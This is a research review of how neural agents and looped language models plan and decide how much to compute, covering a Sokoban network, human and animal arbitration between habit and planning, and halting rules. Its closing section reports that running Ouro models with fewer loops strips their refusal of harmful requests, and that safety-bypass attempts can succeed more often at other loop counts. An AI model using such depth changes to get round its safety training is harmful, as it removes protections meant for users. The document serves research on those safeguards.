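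The network builds routes with kernels, small grids of connection strengths that it applies at every square. One set of kernels detects boxes and targets and marks the first piece of a route beside each. Plan-extension kernels then lengthen these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. The kernels that extend a route straight ahead are stronger than those that turn it, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it. Walls and targets stop it by contributing negative values.

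The same kernels let the network abandon a route. When a route hits a wall, the negative value at its end spreads back along it and erases it square by square. Once the erasure reaches an earlier junction, the network can take a different turn. In one level, the researchers made the negative values positive, and the network then planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the change in 512 levels, at points where part of a plan was about to fade. The plan survived in 85 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 49 per cent for short-term ones.

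If a box has two possible routes that start in different directions, the short-term channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four other networks that they trained separately. Their account also let them fix the original network's failure on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, which extra computing time had not solved. The network's plans faded with distance, so they multiplied the weights that maintain the plans by 1.2. It then solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25 squares.

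### Pacing to gain time

The DRC always runs three ticks per move, so it can compute for longer only by making moves that change nothing. The networks in *Looped Actor* (2026), which play the same puzzles, can instead learn when to halt. The DRC sometimes paces in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points per step. A four-step circle loses 0.4 points, so the 10-point bonus for finishing the level would alone justify the circle if it raised the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points.

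The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues suggests that most of this pacing gives the network time to plan. The pacing usually begins within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete and a mistake may do most harm. Plans scored 51 for accuracy at the start of a circle, compared with 68 at the same points in other levels, and then improved about 60 per cent faster per step than elsewhere. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start of a level eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of still steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

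They also retrained the network with the option of waiting, at a lower penalty than moving. The lower this penalty was, the more the agent waited instead of walking in circles, but the total time it spent on both stayed about the same. Some circles are probably accidental, and the agent also paces when a level has become impossible, but accidents would not explain why waiting replaced so many of the circles. The DRC therefore seems to have learned some arbitration. The same network makes the plan and decides when to think, and it gets time to think by making ordinary moves.

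Planning also continues while the agent makes useful moves. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, trained related networks that run through their layers only once per move. They used Bush and colleagues' probes to compare a two-layer network with a four-layer one. The deeper network had more complete plans at first, but the shallower one caught up over the next few moves, and the two networks performed almost equally well. Networks that could not carry memory from move to move did worse at every computing budget, even with more layers.

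### Does this count as search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues proposed defining search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the plan with the highest value. Producing a plan does not by itself count as search, because a network could do so without considering any alternative.

Improvement with extra computation is not enough to show that a network plans, either. The forum post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that solves mazes in which only one route connects any two points. The network marks the dead ends and spreads the marks back to each junction until only the correct route remains. It needs more steps for bigger mazes, but it never compares two solutions.

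In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search. They saw its plans change, but never found two plans present at once or any record of how good each plan was. The levels where thinking time helped the network most were also not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine the most positions.

The circuit they described the following year changes part of that assessment. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both appear in the path channels at the first tick and grow until one suppresses the other. The DRC thus generates at least partial alternatives and selects between them.

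The evidence that the network evaluates routes is weaker. Negative values remove routes that run into walls, which amounts to checking whether a route is possible. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a route's activation strength also works like an estimate of its value. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it "sort of a value function" in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. But a route's activation strength does not reflect its length, even though each extra step lowers the score.

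They demonstrated this by inserting two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. With two squares missing from each, the network chose the longer route, even though that route would have scored at least 0.6 points lower. With three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network normally chooses short routes because they take less time to complete. On ordinary levels, a preference for short routes therefore predicts its choices about as well as a preference for whichever route connects first. Only an artificial situation like this one can distinguish the two. The test used a single level, but the result fits what the researchers found in the weights.

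The DRC meets the definition of search in a limited sense, when it chooses a route for one box. Nobody has shown that it compares complete solutions by their expected reward. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how it decides when to switch between boxes, which matters because pushing them in the wrong order can make a level unsolvable. They also found that moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no good reason. A general test for this kind of internal simulation would help, but *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), which defines when a network contains a model of the world, excludes such a test from its scope.

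Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the DRC a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Researchers worry that such a system's goal could differ from the one its designers rewarded. In the DRC, the known difference concerns route length and is harmless.

### Planning and policy in the same weights

Researchers can find out which moves AlphaZero's fast policy favours by turning off the tree search and letting the network play alone. They can't do this with the DRC because the kernels that extend its plans also contain its habits, such as continuing in a straight line, and the network reads its next move from the same channels that hold the plan. Erasing those channels makes the network play worse without revealing a separate policy.

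Training another network that cannot carry plans forward does not solve the problem, because a network that learns under that restriction may have different preferences from the full DRC. Guez and colleagues trained a small DRC that lost its memory after every move, and it solved about 95 per cent of the easier levels. Sandmann and colleagues had an easier task with Leela because most of the overriding happened in its last layer. The DRC uses each of its three layers three times per move, and all three layers hold parts of the plan.

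Researchers can still vary how many thinking steps the DRC takes. In levels that it solves only with six extra thinking steps, it puts the first box on a target about four steps too early when it doesn't get them. An unfinished plan explains this better than a preference for an immediate point over finishing the level, because the same network delays that point and earns the ten for finishing when it has time to extend its plan.

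## Agents and brains that learn when to stop and think

The DRC paces in circles to gain time to plan because it originally had no way to wait. Other agents can choose between moving and thinking, with a fixed penalty for each. Much of the work on them draws on research into animals and people, who face the same choice.

### Habits, plans and the revaluation test

Psychologists and neuroscientists distinguish model-free control, which relies on stored values, from model-based control, which uses an internal model to plan. Taking Cedar Street out of habit is model-free, while planning the route is model-based.

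A revaluation test, which changes what an outcome is worth, can show which kind is in control. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a classic version by the psychologist Adams. Rats first learned to press a lever for food. Adams then removed the lever and paired the food with illness. When the lever came back, moderately trained rats left it alone, while extensively trained ones kept pressing.

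A rat that plans can combine two facts, that the lever produces food and that the food is now bad. But the stored value of pressing can't change until the rat presses the lever and gets the bad food. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) explains that experimenters therefore deliver no food in the final stage, so that the stored value can't update during the test. The heavily trained rats had experienced the food's new value, but their behavior at the lever still matched the old one.

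*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task, which is often used to study people. In a space-themed version, the player picks one of two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to the other planet. The player then picks one of two aliens, whose chances of giving treasure drift between 25 and 75 per cent. Suppose a ship flies to its less usual planet and the player wins treasure there. A model-free player tends to pick the same ship again, because that choice led to a reward. A model-based player tends to switch to the other ship, because it usually flies to the planet where the treasure was.

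People do some of each. The standard way to describe their choices is a weighted average:

value of a ship = w × planned value + (1 − w) × stored value

Suppose planning values ship A at 0.54 and ship B at 0.46, while the stored values are 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. The player will favour A if w, the weight on planning, is above about 0.56, and B if it is below. A change in w can therefore reverse the choice even though neither system's ranking has changed.

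The two systems may not be separate in the brain. Daw and colleagues found that signals in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, in proportions that matched the players' choices. They had expected the signals to reflect only model-free predictions.

Planning seems to depend on limited mental resources. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe an experiment in which players had to remember two numbers during some rounds. In those rounds, they relied heavily on stored values and showed almost no sign of planning. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, produced a similar shift away from planning by disrupting a region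 at the front right of the brain.

But the two-step task is an imperfect measure of habit. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) notes that people who misunderstand the instructions can look model-free, that model-free agents can sometimes look model-based, and that tests such as revaluation may measure habits better. The task also gives people little reason to plan. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), Kool, Cushman and Gershman found that simulated players who planned more earned no more reward. When they redesigned the task so that planning earned more reward, participants planned more without being told to.

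### Two accounts of arbitration

In one account, control goes to whichever system has been predicting more reliably. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, use a version in which the brain keeps a running record of each system's errors. The model-free system errs when a reward is better or worse than its stored value predicted, and the model-based system errs when an action leads to an unexpected state. Keeping these records takes little computation, which matters because choosing between the systems would otherwise use up the computation saved by relying on habit.

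This account explains why practice produces habits, since stored values are poor guides at first and improve with experience. Brain scans also offer some support. Kim and colleagues found that activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower side of the front of the brain, tracked the reliability of both systems, and most closely that of whichever was more reliable.

The other account weighs the benefit of planning against its cost. In the model of Keramati and colleagues, the habit system stores a range of possible values for each action as well as an average. The arbiter uses these ranges to estimate how much it would gain by learning an action's true value, x:

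- for the action with the highest average, the gain is (second-highest average − x) if that is positive, and otherwise zero
- for any other action, the gain is (x − highest average) if that is positive, and otherwise zero

Averaging the gain over all the possible values of x gives the value of perfect information. This is the value of computation before subtracting its cost, on the assumption that thinking reveals the truth. The model plans when

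value of perfect information > average reward per second × seconds of planning

The right-hand side is the reward the animal could have earned by acting instead.

Suppose an animal has a stored value of 0.6 for action A, and action B is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8. Planning that reveals B's true value has an even chance of gaining the animal 0.2, so its expected benefit is 0.1. If planning takes two seconds, it is worthwhile as long as the animal normally receives less than 0.05 in reward per second. With practice, the range for B might narrow to between 0.4 and 0.55. The animal would then choose A whatever B's exact value, so it would act from habit instead of planning.

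The model also fits two other observations. Rats new to a maze often pause at a junction and look from one path to the other, but do this less after long training. When two actions are equally valuable, rats stay sensitive to changes in the outcome even after extensive training. In the model, the stored ranges for the two actions continue to overlap, so planning could still change the choice.

But the arbiter in this model estimates the benefit of planning from the habit system's estimates. After the food has been paired with illness, a heavily trained rat still has a high and precise stored value for pressing the lever, so the calculation favours habit, and the planner, which would reject the lever, never runs. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. If verbal instructions change only the information in the planning system, the estimated benefit of planning stays the same.

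The two accounts are compatible. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) describes a view in which uncertainty and the demands of planning are both part of a single calculation of benefits and drawbacks.

### Complexity and uncertainty together

Kim and colleagues tested how the difficulty of planning affects arbitration. Twenty-four people made two choices in a row to win coloured tokens. The second choice had two options in the simple condition and four in the complex one. Each action had two possible results. In the predictable condition, the usual result occurred 90 per cent of the time, and in the uncertain condition, both were equally likely.

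In the best-fitting of 117 models of the participants' choices, complexity made people plan more and uncertainty made them plan less. The researchers had expected complexity to make planning too hard, so that people would rely on habit. People did fall back on habit when both complexity and uncertainty were high. One possible reason is that even a perfect planner could reach its goal only half the time in the uncertain condition, so extra planning brought little benefit. The estimates of how much people planned come from the fitted model, not from direct observation, but the participants' choices were closest to an ideal planner's in conditions where the model predicted they would be.

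Each round of this experiment began with an announcement of what each token was worth, so every round was a small revaluation. A silver token might pay 6 cents, a red one 1 cent and a blue one 9 cents, and the next round might reverse the order. The best model nevertheless included a model-free system that stored separate values for rounds in which silver, red or blue was worth most. A fast policy can therefore respond to a change in value without planning, if training included similar changes and the policy can distinguish between them. To show that a system plans, a revaluation test must use a change that the system could not have learned to handle this way.

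Some researchers doubt that people switch between two separate systems. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026) reproduces several effects of habit with a single system that plans a limited number of steps ahead and relies on stored values beyond that, much as AlphaZero uses its evaluator. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), people had 600 milliseconds to respond. At least half seemed to adjust how much a practised sequence of actions influenced them, depending on whether it suited their current goal.

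### An agent that can imagine a route before moving

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained an agent to decide when to plan and compared it with 94 people on the same task. In each round, a person had 20 seconds to reach a hidden goal in a maze of 16 squares as many times as they could. Each time they reached it, they were moved to a random square. The maze and the goal changed between rounds. To estimate thinking time, the researchers measured how quickly each person responded in rounds where the screen showed the best route, and allowed for that delay in the other rounds. People thought longer when they were further from the goal and before the first move of each new route.

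The agent is a recurrent network with 100 units. It has 20 seconds, and at each step it can either move one square, which takes 400 milliseconds, or imagine a route, called a rollout, which takes 120 milliseconds. In a rollout, the network samples a move from its own policy, predicts where that move would lead, and repeats the process from there until it reaches the predicted goal or has imagined eight moves. It then receives the list of moves and a signal for whether they reached the goal. This input changes the network's internal state, and therefore its policy, while its connection strengths stay fixed.

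After eight million practice rounds, about 30 per cent of the agent's steps were rollouts. They helped for two reasons:

- **Their content.** The researchers made the agent perform a set number of rollouts before returning to the goal. Its routes kept getting shorter up to at least 15 rollouts. When the researchers withheld the results of the rollouts, the improvement was much smaller, so extra processing time explains little of it.
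- **Their timing.** The agent collected fewer rewards when the researchers prevented rollouts, and also when they kept the number the same but moved them to random times.

Like people, the agent thought more when it was far from the goal and at the start of a route. When the researchers made it follow each person's path, its probability of starting a rollout correlated with that person's thinking time at 0.186. This is well above chance but accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation. Distance to the goal alone correlated more strongly with thinking time, at 0.272. Among situations at the same distance, the agent's correlation with human thinking time fell to 0.070. The agent therefore reproduces the broad pattern of human thinking times but predicts individual pauses poorly.

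The researchers also found similarities with recordings from three rats. When a rat pauses, cells in its hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, sometimes fire in a sequence that traces a path through the maze. When the path reached the rat's goal, its first step matched the rat's next move 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for other paths. This fits the idea that the sequences guide choices, but the rat may already have intended to go that way.

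The agent planned less as training went on, and smaller networks often planned more than larger ones. Jensen and colleagues suggest that planning makes up for limited experience and capacity. People understood the task from written instructions, while the agent needed millions of rounds, so people may have a general ability to plan that the agent has to learn from scratch.

### What it means to sample plans from the policy

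This agent has a single policy, which rollouts revise, so planning does not compete with habit for control. A rollout makes its first move more likely if it succeeds and less likely if it fails.

The policy also supplies the imagined moves, so the agent mostly imagines moves it was already likely to make. If the policy gives a move a probability of 2 per cent and stays the same throughout, there is only a 26 per cent chance that at least one of 15 rollouts will start with that move. For a move with a probability of 25 per cent, the chance is 99 per cent. Failed rollouts shift probability towards other moves, so the agent can discover alternatives, but it has no equivalent of AlphaZero's bonus for moves the search has rarely tried. Training doesn't directly encourage informative rollouts either, because the learning signal doesn't pass through them.

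The agent also has no separate evaluator to compare routes. Its network estimates future reward, but the estimate serves as a baseline in training. A rollout returns only the imagined moves and whether they reached the goal, whose location the network predicts. The network's trained connections determine how strongly a success or failure affects the next move. The agent's effective values therefore lie almost entirely in its trained policy, and rollouts mainly help the agent act on them.

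Planning lets this agent adapt to a new goal location in each round, but it probably couldn't help the agent adapt to a change in what the goal is worth. If reaching the goal began to bring a penalty after training, the agent would still treat rollouts that reached it as successes. Each success would make the agent more likely to go there, so further thinking would strengthen the outdated preference. The network receives its latest reward as an input, but it was never trained to avoid a goal after a penalty.

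### Choosing what to think about

Jensen's agent chooses when to think but has only one way of thinking. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks that also choose which computation to run. Each computation is an action that returns information and slightly reduces the reward, but leaves the outside world unchanged. The network learns to maximise its total reward after these reductions.

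In the simplest task, the network chose between two or three snacks of unknown value. Each time it attended to a snack, it received a noisy estimate of that snack's value, and switching to a different snack carried an extra penalty. People did the same task with their own preferences while the researchers tracked their eyes. Both people and the network tended to turn to whichever snack they had considered least. With three snacks, both soon stopped considering the worst one. This is close to the best possible strategy, since further thought about the worst snack would rarely change the choice.

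In a second task, people and the network planned paths through a branching set of places, each of which added or subtracted points. People could see a place's points only while looking at it, and the network incurred a penalty for revealing them. Both tended to explore further along paths that had already collected many points, which makes it easy to miss a path that begins with a loss and ends with a large gain. Raising the penalty strengthened this preference in the network and so affected which outcomes it discovered.

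The network had also learned to respond unevenly to what it found. Finding positive points at a place made it more inclined to visit both that place and the one leading to it. Finding negative points made it less inclined to visit that place, but did not similarly reduce its inclination to visit the one leading to it. Chen and colleagues call these updates optimistic, though they had little effect on the paths the network took.

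The comparison with people is imperfect because their eye movements in the second task reflect gathering information as well as thinking about it. The researchers therefore also compared the network with brain recordings from macaques choosing between two pictures. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, alternated between representing the value of one picture and the other, and did so more often when the rejected picture was more valuable. The network's internal state showed the same pattern.

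In these tasks, the information comes from outside the policy. If a place's points changed after training, the network would get the new number when it looked there and could choose a different path. But training also affects where the network looks, so it could miss the change and keep its old preference.

### A learned switch between reacting and planning

*When to Plan*, by Labiosa and Hanna, takes a more modular approach, with a separate fast policy, planner and arbiter. The agent must reach a goal in as little time as possible. The arbiter can either let the fast policy take one action, which takes one unit of time, or call the planner for a short, medium or long plan, which takes half a unit per step to compute and one unit per step to carry out. A ten-step plan therefore takes 15 units, compared with 10 for ten fast actions. The agent carries out each plan to the end without reconsidering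 it.

The fast policy consists of four networks that learned to imitate the planner on half of the tasks. In tasks with continuous movement, the arbiter measures uncertainty by how much the four proposed actions differ. In the grid puzzles, it measures how evenly the networks' average probabilities are spread over the possible actions. This second measure is high when the networks disagree and also when all four are unsure.

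The arbiter also receives the distance to the goal and its previous choice, along with the same information from its last three decisions. It does not receive a full description of the situation, because an unfamiliar situation could then cause errors in the arbiter as well as in the fast policy.

The table compares the learned arbiter with always using the fast policy and with always planning at whichever fixed length worked best. The first three numeric columns give the average time used, so lower is better.

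| Task | Learned arbiter | Always react | Always plan, best length | Arbiter's decisions to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push, similar to Sokoban | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| DoorKey, finding a key to open a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Fetch, moving a robot arm past obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Navigation in open space | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

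The arbiter's advantage over constant planning was small in DoorKey and Navigation. The last column counts decisions, and one decision to plan can cover many steps, so the column overstates the fast policy's share of the steps.

Removing the measure of uncertainty raised the average time from 24.1 to 36.8, and removing the record of earlier decisions raised it to 43.5. Most of the increase was in Box Push and Fetch. In the other tasks, the arbiter could partly make up for the missing uncertainty measure by tracking whether the agent was getting closer to the goal.

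The arbiter also chose to react more often when planning took more resources. When the researchers added a little randomness to the results of actions, the share of decisions in which it reacted rose from about 45 to 70 per cent, mostly replacing long plans, which unexpected outcomes are most likely to disrupt. All these results depend on a planner with a perfect model of the world. With a learned model, the arbiter would also need to detect when the planner was unreliable.

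In a final experiment on Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, the four networks kept learning from the planner's actions. Each time the arbiter called the planner in an unfamiliar situation, the networks gained examples of what to do there. As they became more certain, the arbiter called the planner less, and eventually the agent only reacted. This process distills search into the fast policy, including the planner's bias toward quick routes.

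An agent trained this way could fail a revaluation test for much the same reason as Adams's heavily trained rats. If certain squares in the maze began to carry a penalty, and the planner's model included it, the four networks would still agree on the old route because they had all learned it from the same planner. The measure of uncertainty would stay low and the agent would still approach the goal at the usual speed, so the arbiter would not call the planner.

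## Networks that choose how many internal steps to run

The arbiter in *When to Plan* chooses between a fast policy and a separate planner, but a network can also vary how much it computes without a planner. Such a network runs the same block of layers repeatedly on its own internal state, and a small added unit determines when it stops and answers. The extra steps produce no text and build no search tree. The Sokoban network also reuses its layers, but always runs them three times per move.

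### Two halting rules

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) adds a halting unit to a recurrent network. After each step, the unit produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. If the numbers are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the total is 0.7 after two steps and 1.6 after three, so the network stops after the third step. Its output is a weighted average of the three steps' outputs. The first two weights are 0.2 and 0.5, and the last is the remainder, 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

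If steps were free, the network would tend to take as many as it could. Training therefore minimises

prediction error + τ × (number of steps + remainder)

The part in brackets is the ponder cost, which is 3.3 in the example. τ sets how heavily that cost is penalized, and the designer has to choose it by hand. The number of steps changes in jumps, so the usual training methods can't reduce it directly. Instead, training shrinks the remainder until the last step becomes unnecessary. Graves found that penalizing the average number of steps instead didn't stop networks from running extra steps. The networks gave the first step nearly all the weight, which kept the average low, and continued computing. They then made the last step's output so large that it dominated the result despite its tiny weight.

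Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, gave the halting unit's number a different meaning. It is the chance of stopping at a step if the network has not stopped before, so the overall chance of stopping at step n is

p(n) = λ(n) × [1 − λ(1)] × … × [1 − λ(n − 1)]

where λ(n) is the halting probability at step n. With the same three numbers, the chance of stopping is 0.2 at the first step, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 at the second, and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 at the third. That leaves 0.04, which goes to a forced fourth step if four is the limit. The average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.36 × 3 + 0.04 × 4 = 2.24 steps.

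PonderNet's training scores the answer at every step and weights each error by the probability of stopping there. It also penalises stopping probabilities that differ greatly from a preset pattern that favours early stops. In use, the network decides at random after each step whether to stop, based on its halting probability, and outputs only the answer from the step where it stops.

### Steps and difficulty on small tasks

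Graves's main test was parity, in which the network receives a list of up to 64 ones and minus ones and must report whether the number of ones is odd. A network that took a single step was wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the penalty on computation was low enough, the error fell below 5 per cent, and the more successful networks took more steps for longer lists. When adding numbers, the most efficient networks used about one more step for each extra digit, as a person does in long addition. On sorting, the error fell from about 12 to 6 per cent, but the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation. The number of steps did not always match the difficulty of the problem. In a task about chains of logical operations, some networks took more than ten steps on a single operation, the easiest case.

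Extra steps barely helped a network that predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time. It ran more steps at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops, but not over random identification numbers. The next digit of such a number is very uncertain, but no amount of computation would reveal it.

On parity, PonderNet was more accurate than Graves's method and used fewer steps. One version settled on about three steps, even though its preset pattern favoured about ten. Banino and colleagues also trained networks on lists of up to 48 ones and minus ones and tested them on lists of 49 to 96. On the longer lists, PonderNet increased its steps to about five and was almost always right, while Graves's method did no better than guessing. Learned halting can still be fragile. In the binary-addition experiments of *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned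 Stochastic Stopping* (2026), PonderNet's method often learned to stop at nearly the same step every time. Training the halting unit by reinforcement learning gave steadier and more accurate results.

### Language models that reuse their layers

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeats a middle block of four layers. The layers before the block encode the text, and the layers after it predict the next token. The number of repetitions varied at random during training, with an average of 32, so a user can choose the number when running the model.

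The benefit of extra repetitions depended heavily on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, Huginn solved none with one repetition and 42 per cent with 32. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, it scored 47 per cent with one repetition, 92 with eight and 94 with 32. On a set of harder science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 repetitions when the prompt contained no example questions, but only after about 32 when it contained 25 or more. The model seems to use extra repetitions partly to take in more of its prompt.

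Huginn has no halting unit, so Geiping and colleagues stopped work on each token once another repetition hardly changed the predicted probabilities. This lowered the score on a conversation benchmark only from 5.63 to 5.56. Under this rule, Huginn took an average of 3.5 more steps on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school maths. The difference is weak evidence of moral deliberation, or of difficulty in general, because the number of steps reflects how soon a prediction settles, and a wrong prediction can settle quickly. Huginn scored only 31 per cent on MMLU, the exam collection that supplied these questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

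*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run all their layers up to four times. On most benchmarks they match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In controlled experiments, looping made a model much better at combining facts but didn't increase its storage capacity, which stayed at about two bits per parameter.

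Ouro's halting unit comes closer than the others to estimating the value of computation. Zhu and colleagues froze the rest of the network and measured how much each further loop reduced the prediction error for each token. They then trained the unit to continue with probability

σ(50 × (improvement − 0.005))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a loop that makes the prediction worse counts as an improvement of zero. The 0.005 acts as the price of a loop. An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90. No improvement gives 0.44, so even a useless loop gets not much less than an even chance. The unit also judges one loop at a time, the same shortcut that Hay and colleagues found tends to end computation too early.

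In *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a learned router chooses which tokens go through the block again. In the main design, with a limit of three repetitions, every token goes through once, two thirds go through at least twice and one third go through three times. The router therefore ranks the tokens but does not set the total number of repetitions. With the same training computation, a version with up to two repetitions averaged 43.1 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 42.3 for an ordinary model with nearly twice as many parameters. The smaller model was also trained on more text, because it used less computation per token. The evidence that important words get more steps is a single illustrated passage, in which "drugs" received three repetitions but "and" received two, more than many words that carry more meaning.

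### What the choice of depth adds

Most of these results compare more steps with fewer, so they do not show that choosing the number separately for each input helps. A network that always ran the average number of steps might do as well. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) tested this in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, using models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a limit of eight repetitions.

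They trained some of the models on a weighted average of all the repetitions, much as Graves did. The halting units of these models predicted an average of fewer than four steps per token. But the usual rule stops a token only once its accumulated chance of stopping reaches 90 per cent, and under that rule tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 steps. The same gap appears in the worked example above, where the accumulated chances are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.96, so the rule would always run three steps even though the average is 2.24. Lowering the threshold made the predictions much worse, because training had never scored the answer from a single step.

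Scoring every step separately worked better, but only with a strong penalty that favoured early stops. Tokens then ran for about three steps, and the model predicted text better than one of the same size that had no halting unit and ran for equally long. When Wu and colleagues kept the same step counts but shuffled them among the tokens, the lead shrank by about two fifths, so the extra steps had gone, to some extent, to the tokens that benefited from them. Most of the lead came from the model's better performance with few steps in general, partly because the comparison model performed poorly with so few. When the researchers retrained the smallest comparison model to run with fewer steps, the lead shrank to about a third of its original size, and most of what remained came from the choice of which tokens got more steps.

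The practical savings were smaller still because servers usually generate many texts at once, and each round lasts until the slowest token stops. With 32 texts, a round took between 4.4 and 4.7 steps instead of three, which erased most of the lead. In the larger Ouro model, individual tokens skipped about a tenth of their loops, but a batch of 32 skipped only about 1 per cent.

Other designs may save more steps. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a model that writes by gradually cleaning up a noisy draft. A stopping rule cut its repetitions from a fixed 12 to about half that with similar quality, mostly by running fewer at the beginning and end of the process. The audio model in *AdaLoop* (2026) still uses Graves's original rule, but its halting unit takes the question as input along with the sound, so that it can learn which kinds of question need fewer passes.

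### More computation without search

Extra steps in a looped network can refine a single answer without choosing between candidates, as a standard method for calculating the square root of 2 does. The method starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces it with the average of the guess and 2 divided by the guess. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, each more accurate than the last. Geiping and colleagues compare their design to gradient descent, which improves a single estimate by small corrections. Huginn's block receives the encoded text again at every repetition so that it can keep correcting its state against the input.

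Looped models differ from AlphaZero, whose extra simulations evaluate further positions and can shift visits from one move to another. As *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) explains, each repetition in a looped model gets information from the previous one only through the state carried over. Nothing in the design generates, scores or records alternatives.

It is harder to establish what happens inside the state. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that in many looped models each layer settles towards its own fixed point, and that each repetition goes through much the same stages as a single pass through an ordinary network. Huginn follows similar paths from different random starting states. Both findings are consistent with refinement but don't rule out search, since a search can also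 reach the same answer from different starting points, and Geiping and colleagues hope that a large enough state could explore several directions at once. The Sokoban network does something like this when it extends competing routes for a box in parallel.

### Whether extra steps change preferences

The most direct evidence concerns one trained preference, refusing harmful requests. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) ran Ouro models with fewer loops but the same weights. The table gives results for the 1.4-billion-parameter version with extra reasoning training.

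| Loops | Maths problems solved | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests helped with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 17% | 62% |
| 2 | 69% | 71% | 6% | 21% |
| 3 | 79% | 86% | 7% | 5% |
| 4 | 78% | 87% | 5% | 4% |

The refusal figures exclude garbled answers, which were common with one loop, so the first row is based on fewer than half of the requests. With two loops, almost every answer was readable. At that depth, the model kept most of its skill at maths but helped with harmful requests five times as often as it did at full depth.

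A probe could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well after one loop as after four, so the model could still detect harm. The later loops seem to link recognising harm to refusing. At one loop, all three models tested had lost a larger share of their refusal behaviour than of their maths. In ordinary models, by contrast, removing a layer or two damaged maths more than refusal, so a general loss of computation doesn't explain the result. The maths comparison is less secure than the probe result, because the difference at one loop was clearly more than chance only in the model shown.

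Ouro's halting unit does not protect against harmful requests. Its average stopping points for harmful and harmless requests never differed by more than 0.06 of a loop. Zhu and colleagues trained the unit on improvements in predicting text, and nothing in that training would make it respond to the stakes of a request.

The model may have different effective values at different depths, since a ranking that puts refusal above harmful help predicts its answers well at four loops and poorly at one. Alternatively, a shallow run may be an unfinished computation, like the Sokoban network's incomplete plans. Under either interpretation, the outcome depends less on the number of steps itself than on whether training covered it. Azizi and colleagues gave Huginn safety training at its final repetition only, and it then helped with 3 per cent of harmful requests at full depth but 19 per cent at four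 repetitions. When they applied the training at randomly chosen depths, the figure stayed at or below 4 per cent from one repetition to 32.

Running more steps can make a model more or less safe. Zhu and colleagues reported that Ouro became safer with each loop, even beyond the four it was trained for. But Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, found that attempts to bypass its safety training could succeed more often when it ran more loops.

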